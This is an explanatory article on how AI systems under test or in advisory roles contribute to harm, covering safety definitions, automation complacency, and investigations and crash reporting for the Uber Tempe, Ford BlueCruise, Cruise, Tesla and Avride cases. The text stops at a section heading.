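# Harm from AI Systems in Testing and Advisory Roles

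## What counts as harm, testing and advice

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems can contribute to death, injury, mental suffering and environmental damage while their developers are still testing them, or when they only advise the person who makes the decision. In March 2018, a self-driving car that Uber was developing struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's software had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never recognized her as a pedestrian, and that the employee in the driver's seat was looking at her phone. Many American hospitals use an alert from the records company Epic that is meant to warn staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. University of Michigan researchers compared the alert with the records of more than 38,000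 hospital stays and found that it had missed 67 percent of patients with sepsis, according to the website Patient Safety Solutions.

Uber's car was still being tested and the sepsis alert only gives advice, but both could harm people. Developers expect errors in any unfinished product, as the NTSB pointed out, but Uber's developers were looking for them on public roads, among people who had no part in the experiment. Advice can cause harm indirectly, since a nurse who takes an alert's silence as a good sign may be slower to call a doctor. *On the Meaning of AI Safety* (Habli, 2024) distinguishes between AI that controls a driverless car, which affects the world directly, and a system that supports clinical decisions, which affects it through the clinician, who has the final say.

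### Testing, advice and supervised use

A system has a *testing role* when people use it while it is still under development or evaluation, in a setting where it can affect real people or surroundings. For example, a new alert has a testing role when a hospital tries it out on current patients, because it can affect their care. The Michigan researchers' evaluation of the sepsis alert doesn't fit this definition, since they worked from past records and nothing they found could change the care those patients had received.

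A system has an *advisory role* when it gives a score, alert, recommendation or answer and a person decides what to do. The absence of an alert is also advice if staff rely on the system to alert them. The testing and advisory roles can overlap, as when a hospital tests a new alert on a working ward.

Supervised use, in which the system acts and a person has the job of correcting it, is the borderline case. Uber's car had an *automated driving system* (ADS), the software and hardware that perform the whole driving task while engaged. It also had a *safety operator*, a person paid to watch a system under test and take over when it fails. Unlike advice, which has no effect until somebody acts on it, a supervised system's actions go ahead unless somebody steps in, so a few seconds of inattention are enough to let an error through. Owners of ordinary cars with driver assistance have much the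 same job as the safety operator, but without the training.

Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) observe in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* that partial automation of tasks such as driving and diagnosis has usually assumed human oversight and treated it as a central control on risk. This control may be weaker than it looks, they add, because the person often cannot see how the software reached its output, and because staff in some organizations do not feel safe disagreeing with that output.

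### Which harms belong to safety

*Physical harm* is death, bodily injury, illness or damage to property. *Environmental harm* is damage to ecosystems, air, water, soil or non-human animals. *Psychological harm* is lasting distress, or damage to a person's mental health or thinking. It includes depression that a chatbot made worse, but not an irritating exchange with a chatbot.

People disagree about whether all of these belong under "safety", and whether anything else does. Habli defines AI safety as freedom from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI, where risk combines the likelihood and severity of a harm. This definition doesn't specify which harms count. Engineers in system safety, a discipline that developed around reactors and aircraft, traditionally counted physical harm to people and property, and later added harm to the environment.

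*Risk of What?* (Fearnley, Cairns and colleagues, 2025), a draft paper from the University of York, argues for adding psychological harm, and nothing else, to this list. Older systems mostly followed fixed rules within a single industry, so engineers lost little by looking only at physical damage. But conversational AI can produce abusive material or manipulate the people who use it. The paper also discusses Dora, an automated assistant that holds telephone consultations with patients of Britain's National Health Service. If Dora takes all the easy cases, clinicians will see only the hard ones and may burn out faster. This is a forecast, and the paper's examples in general show that psychological harm can happen, but not how often. The UK's Online Safety Act of 2023 provides a legal precedent by defining harm as "physical or psychological".

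The proposal also depends on whether existing methods can handle this kind of harm. Fearnley and colleagues test this with a bow-tie diagram, a standard risk assessment tool. The analyst puts an unwanted event in the middle, in this case toxic output from a chatbot. The left side shows its causes, such as poor monitoring by the developer, and controls that might prevent it, such as more adversarial testing. The right side shows the consequences, minor and major psychological harm, and controls that might limit them, such as a cap on how much a person can use the system. The example is deliberately simple. It shows that the harm fits the diagram, but it doesn't show that anybody can yet put reliable probabilities on it.

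Their threshold for psychological harm is low enough to include brief frustration and sadness. They argue that a stricter test, such as requiring a psychiatric diagnosis, would not reflect what users experience. A low threshold for harm does not make every annoying system unsafe, because a system is unsafe only when the risk is unacceptable.

They would leave out systemic harm, meaning damage to whole communities or social structures, such as racial discrimination in access to health care or the erosion of democratic norms. Their main reason is that such harms build up slowly and indirectly and depend on politics, culture and the economy, so an analyst cannot identify them from a system's outputs or estimate their likelihood with the usual techniques. They also argue that including these harms would make the word "safety" too broad to mean much. They quote the Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas,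 who complained that the declaration from the 2023 AI Safety Summit had stretched the concept to "pretty much all values under the sun". They still consider discrimination important, but assign it to the ethics of AI, a wider subject that includes safety.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, take the opposite view. They hold that a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from AI, and they count bias and loss of privacy as such harms. They reject the idea that engineering methods should set the field's boundary. They argue that a language model produces hate speech for the same reason it produces bomb-making instructions, which is the text its developers trained it on, and that a boundary between the two hides this shared cause. They also argue that if only work that uses engineering methods counts as safety, other useful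 work loses priority, its experts lose their place in policy discussions, and companies can profess a commitment to safety while ignoring that work.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because Harding and Kirk-Giannini are defining a field of research, while the York group is deciding what a safety assessment should cover. One could accept that research on discrimination belongs to AI safety and still doubt that a bow-tie diagram is the right way to study it. They do disagree about harms that the available methods can't handle. The York group narrows the scope of the assessment, while Harding and Kirk-Giannini would bring in other methods.

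The exclusion is also narrower than it first appears. Fearnley and colleagues mention people whom faulty systems have falsely accused of debt or helped to put in jail, and they presume that these people suffered psychologically. A safety assessment therefore still includes the harm a biased system does to individuals. It leaves out the pattern across a population, which a case-by-case count can easily miss.

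Porter, Habli and colleagues at York (2023) try a middle course in *A Principles-Based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems*. They take the structured argument that engineers use to justify a claim of safety and apply it to the broader claim that using a system is ethically acceptable. One branch of the argument covers justice, and it requires developers to show that benefits and risks fall fairly on the people affected. Habli and McDermid, who both worked on the paper, also put their names to the draft that keeps systemic harm out of safety. The two positions are consistent because the paper requires a rigorous argument about discrimination but places it under justice rather than safety. So far the method has been applied only to a hypothetical robotaxi service, so we don't yet know whether it would catch real discrimination.

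In a later paper, *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, Fearnley and Habli (2025) say that safety science already counted severe psychological injury, such as trauma, as harm. On their account, only the milder effects, such as low mood and reduced wellbeing, are new. They take no position on whether this widening is progress. They argue that it encourages developers to state which harms they have considered, but that a concept that covers everything becomes useless in practice.

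### From hazard to harm

A *hazard* is a condition of the system that can lead to harm. Habli gives the example of misclassifying a "slow down" sign in fog. A car with this weakness has it even in clear weather, and even if nobody is ever hurt. If the car fails to slow down in fog but the driver brakes just in time, the event is a *near miss*, which could have led to harm but did not. If the car hits someone, the event is an *incident*, meaning one in which an AI system directly or indirectly led to harm. Laws that require companies to report incidents set their own thresholds. Habli treats unintended harm as a safety matter and malicious harm as a security event.

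Published lists of AI harms often blur these terms. AIAAIC, a group that tracks AI incidents, notes in a piece on the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's site that a Microsoft taxonomy lists "inadequate fail-safes" as a harm. An inadequate fail-safe is a hazard, and anyone who counts it as a harm will report damage where none has yet occurred.

A *contributing factor* is a condition without which the harm would have been less likely or less severe. Saying that an AI contributed to a death claims only this, while saying that it caused the death suggests that its failure was the main reason, and perhaps the only one worth discussing. For example, the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, a summary of the investigation into the Tempe crash, gives the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It lists Uber's poor risk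 assessment, the pedestrian's decision to cross away from a crosswalk, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing among the contributing factors. It doesn't list the software's failure to recognize the woman separately, but that failure still meets the definition, because a car that had recognized her and predicted her path would have been less likely to hit her.

Investigators ask whether the harm would have been less likely or less severe if one condition had been different and everything else the same. The NTSB asked this about the operator and concluded that, if she had been attentive, she would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and respond, which was probably enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It also asked about the emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car and Uber had switched off. Volvo's simulations suggested that this braking might have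 prevented the crash or reduced its force. The answer can be yes for several conditions at once, so it makes no sense to say that the AI caused a certain percentage of a death.

Judging harm from advice takes an extra step, because advice has its effect through somebody's decision. A missing sepsis alert changed nothing if the doctor had already recognized the condition and started treatment, but it may have changed a great deal if she was undecided. The harm also depends on what the alert is compared with. A poor alert may be worse than a good one but still better than none, or it may be worse than none because staff relied on it. The Michigan figure of 67 percent is the share of patients missed, not the share injured. Epic disputed the study, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

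### Complacency and bias

*Automation complacency* is the decline in a person's watchfulness when a system usually works. Researchers have found it in air traffic control and simulated industrial monitoring, and accident investigators have found it in aviation and in the grounding of a passenger ship. The research that the NTSB reviewed suggests that people are worse at noticing failures when failures are rare. Improving the software can therefore weaken the human check on it. There may still be fewer accidents overall, but a developer cannot assume that an operator who caught one error in ten will still catch one in ten once errors are less frequent.

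*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow a system's advice, or treat its silence as reassurance, despite contrary evidence. A doctor shows it if she prescribes a dose that looks wrong to her because the software recommended it, or if she sees a feverish, confused patient and waits because no alert has sounded. It differs from complacency, which is a failure to look, because a person with automation bias may look carefully and still give the machine's output too much weight. The remedies therefore differ too. An eye-tracking camera can detect complacency, but not whether a doctor who is reading the screen trusts it too much.

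Both tendencies undermine a common defense of AI systems that are being tested or giving advice, which is that a person was there to catch the mistake. The system's own track record and output affect how well that person watches and judges, so the person is not an independent safeguard.

### Safety cases

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. It breaks that overall claim into smaller ones, each of which needs its own support. For a test car, one smaller claim might be that the safety operator will take over in time, supported by measurements of how operators behave late in a shift. Britain's nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, after the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, and the offshore oil industry followed after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988. Habli and colleagues, who favor the method,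 acknowledge that it can become mere paperwork and that industries have adopted it because it seems sensible, without conclusive evidence that it works.

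## Accident investigations of self-driving and driver-assistance systems

A safety case is an argument, made in advance, that a system will be safe enough. Accident investigators start with a death and work back to the safeguards that should have prevented it. In the United States, the NTSB investigates serious transport accidents. It determines a probable cause and recommends changes, but it cannot order them and does not assign blame. Federal law bars the use of its reports in civil suits for damages. Its account of the Tempe crash is unusually precise because Uber's test car logged how its software classified the pedestrian from moment to moment.

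### The last six seconds in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, the car, a modified Volvo XC90, was on its second lap of an 11.2-mile test route. Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, was pushing her bicycle across the road, well away from any crosswalk. Streetlights lit the dry road, and nothing blocked the operator's view of her. The table is based on the log that the NTSB published.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification | Predicted path or action |
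|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Traveling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Standing still and traveling along the next lane by turns |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Traveling along the next lane |
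| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane; the car plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; the software recognizes an emergency and holds off braking |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | An alert sounds and the car plans a gentle slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | | The operator turns the wheel |

The sensors worked, and the software tracked Herzberg until the car hit her, but it failed to predict where she would go. It predicted each object's path from its past positions and a typical goal. For example, it expected a vehicle in a lane to continue along that lane. But whenever an object's classification changed, the software discarded the past positions and started again. Herzberg was walking across the road the whole time, but the software repeatedly discarded the positions that showed this.

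Uber's software couldn't predict the woman's path from typical goals either. It had none for unknown objects, and its developers had not given pedestrians the goal of crossing away from a crosswalk. The software could still have predicted such a crossing from her observed movement if it had consistently classified her as a pedestrian, but it never did.

By 1.2 seconds before impact, the software had determined that a collision was imminent. Uber defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 meters per second squared (0.71 g) or increasing the braking force faster than a set limit. In an emergency, the software delayed braking for one second while it checked that the hazard was real. The operator was supposed to take over during that second, but the software did not alert her when the delay began. Uber chose this delay because it feared that false alarms would cause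 violent maneuvers.

After that second, Uber's software would brake hard only if doing so could still prevent the collision, not merely to soften the impact. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gently. The alert came 0.2 seconds before the car struck Herzberg at 39 mph. The car had lost a few miles per hour before impact, mainly because it was slowing for a planned right turn. The operator looked up about a second before impact and braked 0.7 seconds after it.

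### What harder braking could have done

A standard formula gives a rough idea of what Uber's braking rules cost. A car that travels at speed $v_0$ and brakes at a constant deceleration $a$ over a distance $d$ ends up at speed

$$v_f = \sqrt{v_0^2 - 2ad}$$

The following calculation is an illustration, not an NTSB finding. When the software recognized the emergency, the car was traveling at 43.2 mph, or 19.3 meters per second. Based on the logged speeds, it was about 22.3 meters (73 feet) from the point of impact. If it had immediately braked at Uber's limit of 7 meters per second squared, it would have hit Herzberg at about 7.8 meters per second, or 17 mph, with roughly a fifth of the energy of the actual impact. Stopping before it reached her would have required braking at about 8.4 meters per second squared, which was above Uber's limit but below the 9 meters per second squared that Tempe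 police estimated the car could achieve on that road.

The formula overstates how much the car could have slowed because it assumes full braking from the first instant. Uber also limited the rate at which braking force could increase to 5 meters per second cubed, so the car would have needed 1.4 seconds to reach maximum braking. With that limit, it would still have hit her at between 31 and 35 mph, depending on how much it was already slowing.

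When the one-second delay ended, the car was about 3.5 meters from Herzberg and traveling at 40.5 mph. Full braking at Uber's limit from that point would have reduced the impact speed only to about 37 mph, so the rule against braking to soften an impact made little difference by then. The 4.4 seconds of failed prediction before the emergency mattered more than either the delay or the rule. Uber later simulated the crash with software from September 2018, which classified the pedestrian correctly, began to brake more than four seconds before the original moment of impact, and avoided her.

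### Safeguards that Uber removed or never had

Since the NTSB expected unfinished software to make mistakes, it concentrated on what else could have protected a pedestrian when the software failed.

Volvo's emergency braking and collision warning could both detect pedestrians, but they switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The companies said this was because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to choose between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk across the road. In 17 of them, its braking slowed the car enough for her to get past, and in the other three it cut the impact speed to under 10 mph. Volvo assumed perfect sensors and had an interest in the outcome. However, when Thatcham Research, a British testing organization, restaged the crash on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle, the standard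 Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. After the crash, Uber resolved both conflicts by moving its radars to another frequency and agreeing with Volvo on which system's commands would take priority.

Uber had also cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. Until the autumn of 2017, one operator watched the road and the other took notes on the system's behavior. Uber then installed a tablet that simplified the note-taking and gave both jobs to the driver, which let it put more cars on the road. A second operator might have seen Herzberg, and would have discouraged the driver from watching television.

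Uber filmed its operators, but supervisors rarely watched the video. Between April 2017 and February 2018, the company caught 18 operators breaking its phone rule and dismissed nine of them, so it had reason to suspect that the problem went beyond one careless employee. The NTSB found no sign that anyone had checked video of the operator in the Tempe crash. She had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode and had earned a performance reward. On the night of the crash, she was streaming a television show. She looked down toward her phone for 34 percent of the time the car was moving, including once for 26.5 seconds on the stretch of road where the crash happened.

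Uber's self-driving division had no safety department, no dedicated safety manager and no formal safety plan. It trained operators to expect jaywalkers, and operators told investigators that they encountered jaywalkers on the job. The test fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times, yet the software still could not allow for jaywalking pedestrians. Someone responsible for comparing the hazards operators encountered with those the software could handle might have noticed the gap.

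### Whether the probable cause is fair

There is a reasonable case for naming the operator's inattention as the probable cause and Uber's failings only as contributing factors. Watching the road was her whole job, and she was breaking a rule she knew. Her distraction was also deliberate, unlike the gradual loss of attention that boredom can cause. An attentive driver could have stopped in time by braking within 1.9 seconds of coming out of the last curve.

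But Volvo's braking system, which could not be distracted as a human operator can, would probably also have made the crash less likely. The NTSB called the operator's long distraction a typical effect of automation complacency and said people are very poor at this kind of monitoring. A company that relies on a safeguard with a known weakness and removes the others makes an accident more likely, whoever the operator is. The agency's chairman at the time, Robert Sumwalt, called the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions", according to the trade magazine Heavy Duty Trucking. Its vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, wrote that Uber's managers had also been complacent in dropping the second operator because testing was going so well.

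The ranking is best read as showing which failure came last. It is a poor guide to prevention, because someone who read only the probable cause might conclude that Uber needed better operators. The NTSB evidently disagreed, since it addressed all six of its recommendations to organizations.

### What became of the recommendations

Uber had already made many changes by the time the NTSB published its report in November 2019. When it resumed testing in December 2018, it drove only on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph, with two people in each car and a camera that sounded a chime if the driver looked away for several seconds. It left Volvo's braking on, removed the one-second delay and allowed hard braking to soften an impact. The NTSB asked it to finish building a safety management system, a company-wide process for finding and controlling risks.

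According to the NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations*, the agency closed that request in April 2024, after another developer bought Uber's self-driving division. In December 2020, it had closed a request for the national association of motor vehicle administrators to brief the states. A closing date alone doesn't establish that anyone completed the work.

The NTSB's recommendations to government have fared worse. It asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, to require a safety self-assessment from every company testing self-driving cars on public roads, and to evaluate the assessments. NHTSA (2020) declined, replying that developers did not agree on how to judge such information and that voluntary disclosure was the best and quickest way to advance transparency and safety. NHTSA's *ADS-Equipped Vehicle Safety, Transparency,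 and Evaluation Program* (2025) later proposed an oversight program, but it too was voluntary. The NTSB's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems and Automated Driving Systems*, a page updated in April 2026, lists both requests as "Open – Unacceptable Response". The NTSB also asked Arizona to make developers apply for permission to test and to have experts review the applications, and was still awaiting a response to both requests more than six years later.

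NHTSA had a reasonable concern, because a mandatory report can become a formality if nobody knows how to grade it. But some of what the NTSB wanted checked doesn't require an agreed measure of software quality. For example, a reviewer could have asked Uber whether anyone monitored its operators' attention, and how often. Voluntary disclosure had also left large gaps. In 2019, the NTSB counted 16 companies that had submitted a self-assessment, while 62 held permits to test in California.

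### Two Ford crashes in which nothing braked

Partially automated cars already on sale also depend on a watchful person. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary Vehicles* (2026) examines two crashes of Ford Mustang Mach-Es eight days apart in early 2024. Both cars were using BlueCruise, a Ford system that steers and controls speed on certain highways while the driver watches the road with hands off the wheel. In San Antonio, one Mach-E was traveling at 74.7 mph when it hit a Honda stopped in the center lane of an interstate, killing the Honda's driver. In Philadelphia, the other was traveling at 72.4 mph through a work zone with a 45 mph limit when it hit two stationary cars, killing both drivers.

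According to the recorded data, neither the driver nor the car braked or steered before impact in either crash. In both crashes, a driver ahead of the Ford had swerved around the obstacle moments earlier. An alert driver could therefore have avoided the obstacle, though perhaps only barely, since the driver who swerved in Philadelphia then lost control and hit the barriers.

Ford's adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from traffic ahead, is designed to ignore stationary vehicles at speeds above 65 mph. At long range its sensors can mistake a sign or a bridge support for a stopped car, and braking hard for a false alarm is dangerous on a highway. But the hands-free mode worked at up to 80 mph, so between 65 and 80 mph a Mach-E could steer itself while its cruise control ignored a stopped car in its lane. The owner's manual did not mention the 65 mph limit. Automatic emergency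 braking was a separate system with no such limit, but Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect current systems of this type to detect a stationary vehicle with enough confidence to brake in conditions like these, at night and at high speed. Uber had accepted its one-second delay also to avoid false alarms, and both companies relied on the person at the wheel to respond when the system did not brake for a real hazard.

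Ford's system monitored the driver with a camera and gave a warning if the driver looked away from the road for more than five seconds straight. A car at 74.7 mph covers about 550 feet in five seconds. A brief glance at the road restarted the count, so a driver could spend most of a minute looking at the navigation screen without a warning. The NTSB concluded that the San Antonio driver was probably distracted by that screen. The system also could not distinguish between looking at the road and looking at a phone held up in the driver's line of sight to the road. The Philadelphia driver was impaired by alcohol and was probably using her phone.

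The NTSB again listed the drivers' failure to respond first. In the San Antonio case, it also listed the system's inability to detect and respond to the stopped car as a contributing factor, but it had not listed the software's failure separately in Tempe. In Philadelphia, it cited Ford's poor integration of speed control with BlueCruise, which allowed excessive speed even in a work zone. The agency may have expected more of a finished product than of a prototype. Its lists of contributing factors reflect judgments about who should have prevented what, as well as the mechanics of the crash, so counting "AI failures" from these lists would be misleading.

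### A maneuver after impact, and an incomplete account

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet. Developers build pulling over into driverless cars as a fallback because it is normally the safe thing to do after a collision. In this case it caused serious harm because the software did not recognize where the woman was.

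Cruise's first public statements, and its first written report to NHTSA, left out the dragging. Anyone who relied on them would have recorded that the car was unlucky and stopped promptly, and would have missed the dragging, which a developer most needed to fix. Habli and colleagues cite the suspension of Cruise's San Francisco service that year, after a series of pedestrian injuries, as a notable example of harm from self-driving cars, alongside the Tempe crash.

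### How first attributions fail

People can also blame the software too quickly. On June 19, 2026, a Tesla Model 3 sped off the end of a residential street in Katy, Texas, and hit a house, killing a 76-year-old woman inside. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the driver told the sheriff's office he had been using the car's self-driving technology. He also said he had passed out, according to The Next Web's *The driver who crashed a Tesla into a Texas home at 70*. Within days, Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI, replied on social media that the driver had overridden the system by pressing the accelerator to the floor.

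The preliminary findings in the NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026) supported Tesla's account. The driver had engaged Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which requires constant human attention despite its name. Data from the car indicated that he then overrode the system by pressing the accelerator to 100 percent, and that the car was traveling at more than 70 mph on a street with a 30 mph limit. It was true that the system was "engaged at the time of the crash", but that description gave almost the opposite impression of what had happened. Tesla's account was more accurate, but Tesla also had the most to lose, and outsiders had no independent check on its account until July 15.

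Some coverage then erred in the other direction. The Next Web's summary reported the NTSB as saying that the driver, not the software, caused the crash, but the NTSB had not yet determined a probable cause. Condon (2026), in *Runaway Tesla that crashed into a grandmother's living room was actually being*, was more careful in the text than in the headline, writing that the finding suggested the software was not to blame. According to Covering Katy News, prosecutors had charged the driver with manslaughter on July 1, two weeks before the preliminary report. It was still unclear why he pressed the pedal and whether the car's design contributed, for instance by letting him reach that speed on such a street.

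The Tempe operator's account was similarly unreliable. She told investigators that her personal phone was in her purse and that she had been attending to the car's tablet just before the crash. The tablet's log showed no interaction, and the streaming service's records showed that the television show was playing throughout the trip. A driver's first explanation may be self-serving or confused, so it is weak evidence about what an automated system did.

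### What investigators can and cannot establish

Investigators can correct such accounts because they compare records that different parties made for different purposes. In Tempe, Volvo's modules had logged the car's movements separately from Uber's system, and the NTSB confirmed that the two records agreed. Investigations are also one of the few kinds of evidence that connect details of a system's software to staffing decisions. The NTSB had access to training plans, disciplinary records and supervisors, so it could explain why nobody had noticed that an operator watched television at work.

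Accident investigations depend on what the vehicle recorded. None of the Mach-E's recorders stored whether its speed-limiting cruise control was on or what speed limit it had detected. The NTSB has asked NHTSA to require new cars with partial automation to record how these systems behave. Estimates of what would have happened under a different design are even weaker evidence, because they often come from manufacturers' simulations. Investigations are also slow. The Tempe report took 20 months and the Ford report about 25, and a developer can replace the software under examination in that time.

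Even a large number of investigations cannot establish an accident rate. Condon reports that by July 2026, NHTSA had opened 46 special investigations over a decade into crashes involving Tesla's self-driving or driver-assistance technology, and that more than a dozen of those crashes were fatal. The agency picks cases that look important, so they overrepresent deaths and unusual failures. They leave out uneventful trips and most occasions when a driver took over in time. They may also miss serious crashes that nobody linked to the software. The NTSB found that Ford was slow to learn of crashes involving its own system, and that NHTSA's data on such crashes are probably incomplete. A single investigation can disprove a claim that operators will always take over in time. Estimating how often operators fail to do so, or whether the cars crash more than human drivers do, requires a count of all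 crashes and of the miles driven, which is closer to what test fleets report to regulators.

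## Crash reports from self-driving test fleets

Since June 2021, NHTSA has required companies that make or operate automated vehicles in the United States to report certain crashes. The requirement, called the Standing General Order, covers prototypes and finished products, with or without a safety operator on board. According to NHTSA's guide to the data, *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the agency's earlier sources of timely crash reports were limited and inconsistent. The reports now required come much closer to a full count of crashes than accident investigations do, but companies don't have to report how many miles their vehicles drove.

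### What companies must report

NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), the current version, applies only to the companies it names, which numbered 106 in May 2026. It covers automated driving systems and "Level 2" driver assistance, meaning partial automation such as Ford's BlueCruise. If the system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before a crash on a public road, what happened in the crash determines whether and when the company must report it.

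| Result of the crash | Automated driving system | Level 2 driver assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Death, trip to a hospital for treatment, air bag deployment, or impact with a vulnerable road user | Within five days | Within five days |
| Tow-away of any vehicle | Within five days | No report |
| Other property damage above $1,000 | By the 15th of the next month | No report |
| Lesser property damage, if the automated vehicle crashed alone or struck something | By the 15th of the next month | No report |

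A vulnerable road user is anyone outside a motor vehicle with more than three wheels, such as a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist.

The 30-second window includes crashes in which a person took over just before impact, so a report shows that the system was on shortly before the crash, but not that it contributed. The reported facts may also be wrong. A customer's complaint, a news story or a lawsuit is enough to start the reporting period, and the company must report even if it has not verified the allegation. It must pass on new information it receives later, but it doesn't have to look for it. Fines for late, incomplete or untruthful reports can reach $27,874 per violation per day.

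Companies can report only the crashes they know about. A manufacturer whose cars transmit data after a crash will learn of more crashes than one that waits for owners to call, so it may look worse. Companies can also ask NHTSA to keep three items confidential: the system version, whether the vehicle was within the conditions the system was designed for, and the narrative of the crash. Hill and Parkinson (2026) raised these redactions as a problem in November, in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*. Without the narrative, outsiders may learn that Tesla's system was on during a fatal crash but not what it did.

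### The 2025 revision and the 2026 renewal

NHTSA's revised reporting rules, in force since June 16, 2025, mostly reduced paperwork. The agency dropped a one-day reporting deadline for some crashes and introduced the $1,000 threshold, under which a company no longer has to report most minor scrapes where someone else hits its automated vehicle. It also stopped requiring several companies to report the same crash, or any company to file a monthly report when it had nothing to report. Counts from before and after June 2025 are not directly comparable, because the new rules alone could cause a drop.

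The revision also removed tow-aways as a reason to report Level 2 crashes. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* criticized this change. A crash can wreck a car without setting off an air bag or sending anyone to a hospital, and NHTSA may no longer learn of such crashes.

The 2026 renewal left these duties unchanged. The order runs for three years from April 2025, but NHTSA also needs approval from the White House budget office to collect the information. NHTSA asked for three more years of approval in a May notice, *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), and declined to require reports of total mileage or near misses. It argued that both would add to companies' work, and that the order is an early-warning mechanism, not a program for comparing technologies. It can still demand mileage from a company once it opens an investigation.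 NHTSA also plans to make the order a permanent regulation, which would reopen the question of whether to require mileage and near-miss reports.

The agency's position is reasonable for finding defects, because a video of a car steering into a van is worth investigating however many miles the fleet has driven. But the public cannot tell from the reports alone whether a fleet is becoming safer.

### The Avride crashes

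On May 6, 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into Avride, a developer whose cars had been carrying passengers for Uber in Dallas since December. Crash reports filed under the order prompted the inquiry, according to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), which opened the case. Agency staff had watched videos of 16 crashes in Dallas and Austin. In each crash, the automated system was driving and a safety operator was in the driver's seat.

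The videos showed Avride's cars changing lanes into vehicles beside them or into their path. The cars also failed to slow for slow or stopped vehicles ahead, failed to avoid vehicles entering their lane, and hit stationary objects partly blocking the lane. NHTSA wrote that this might indicate "inappropriate assertiveness and insufficient competence". The crashes caused property damage and one alleged minor injury. The Next Web reported that the injury happened in December 2025, when an Avride car clipped the open door of a parked pickup truck. Another car turned into a van during a lane change, and one hit a dumpster.

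Avride told TechCrunch (2026) that it had made technical and operational changes to address each crash it reported between December and March. It also said that its crashes per mile had steadily fallen, but its statement did not include mileage figures.

On August 19, Avride filed a recall covering 223 vehicles, which NHTSA published as *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026). The defective software could steer a car toward or into the next lane without yielding or leaving a safe margin, sometimes in an abrupt reaction to a developing conflict. Avride owns all of the vehicles, so the remedy was a software update to its own fleet. Between January and March, it had released three updates that restricted sideways movements and blocked lane changes when the software identified a possible conflict. Avride said it finished installing them on April 27, nine days before the inquiry opened.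 The recall therefore largely formalized a repair that Avride said it had already made, but it also included a new collision warning for operators, which the company was still installing in August.

That repair deals with sideways movements, but the filing describes no remedy for the failures to slow for stopped vehicles, which NHTSA had also listed. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system*, an online register entry, showed no outcome for the inquiry as of December 5, 2026.

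The two documents also give different crash counts. NHTSA's opening document lists 18 report numbers, but three of them are successive versions of one report, which leaves 16 crashes. According to Avride's recall filing, NHTSA cited 21 at the opening and asked about "the 21 incidents" in a formal request on June 26. NHTSA may have added five reports by then, and Avride may have attached the later total to the earlier date, but neither document confirms this. The safest reading is that NHTSA described 16 crashes in May and that Avride reviewed at least 21 incidents before the recall.

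### Why the operators did not prevent them

In May, Avride declined to tell TechCrunch why its operators had not intervened. Part of the reason, according to the later recall filing, was that the car could begin to move sideways with so little warning, even with its turn signal on, that the operator did not have time to prevent a collision. This is plausible when another vehicle is already alongside, because the car has only a few feet to cross.

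That explanation is less convincing for a dumpster or a stopped vehicle, which an attentive driver can usually see well ahead. Even then, the operator loses time waiting to see whether the car will brake by itself. The Autopian's *This autonomous vehicle firm is being investigated for crashes* raised inattention as another possibility but called it speculation. In Tempe, investigators had video of the operator and records from her streaming service. Nobody has published comparable evidence about Avride's operators.

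If Avride's explanation is right, the operators were not at fault, but the case for relying on them is weaker. Even an attentive operator can't correct an error that leaves less time than a person needs to react. A developer that relies on operators would have to compare the time available with human reaction time for each kind of error, and find another safeguard where the time is too short.

Crash reports, like accident investigations, leave out the errors that operators catch in time. If Avride's operators caught 90 percent of the errors that would otherwise have led to a crash, 16 crashes would imply about 160 such errors. A catch rate of 99 percent would imply about 1,600. Avride has some of the information needed to estimate the rate, since before the recall it examined near misses and *disengagements*, occasions when the automated system stopped driving. The order does not require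 Avride to report near misses or disengagements.

### Two analyses of 1,493 crashes

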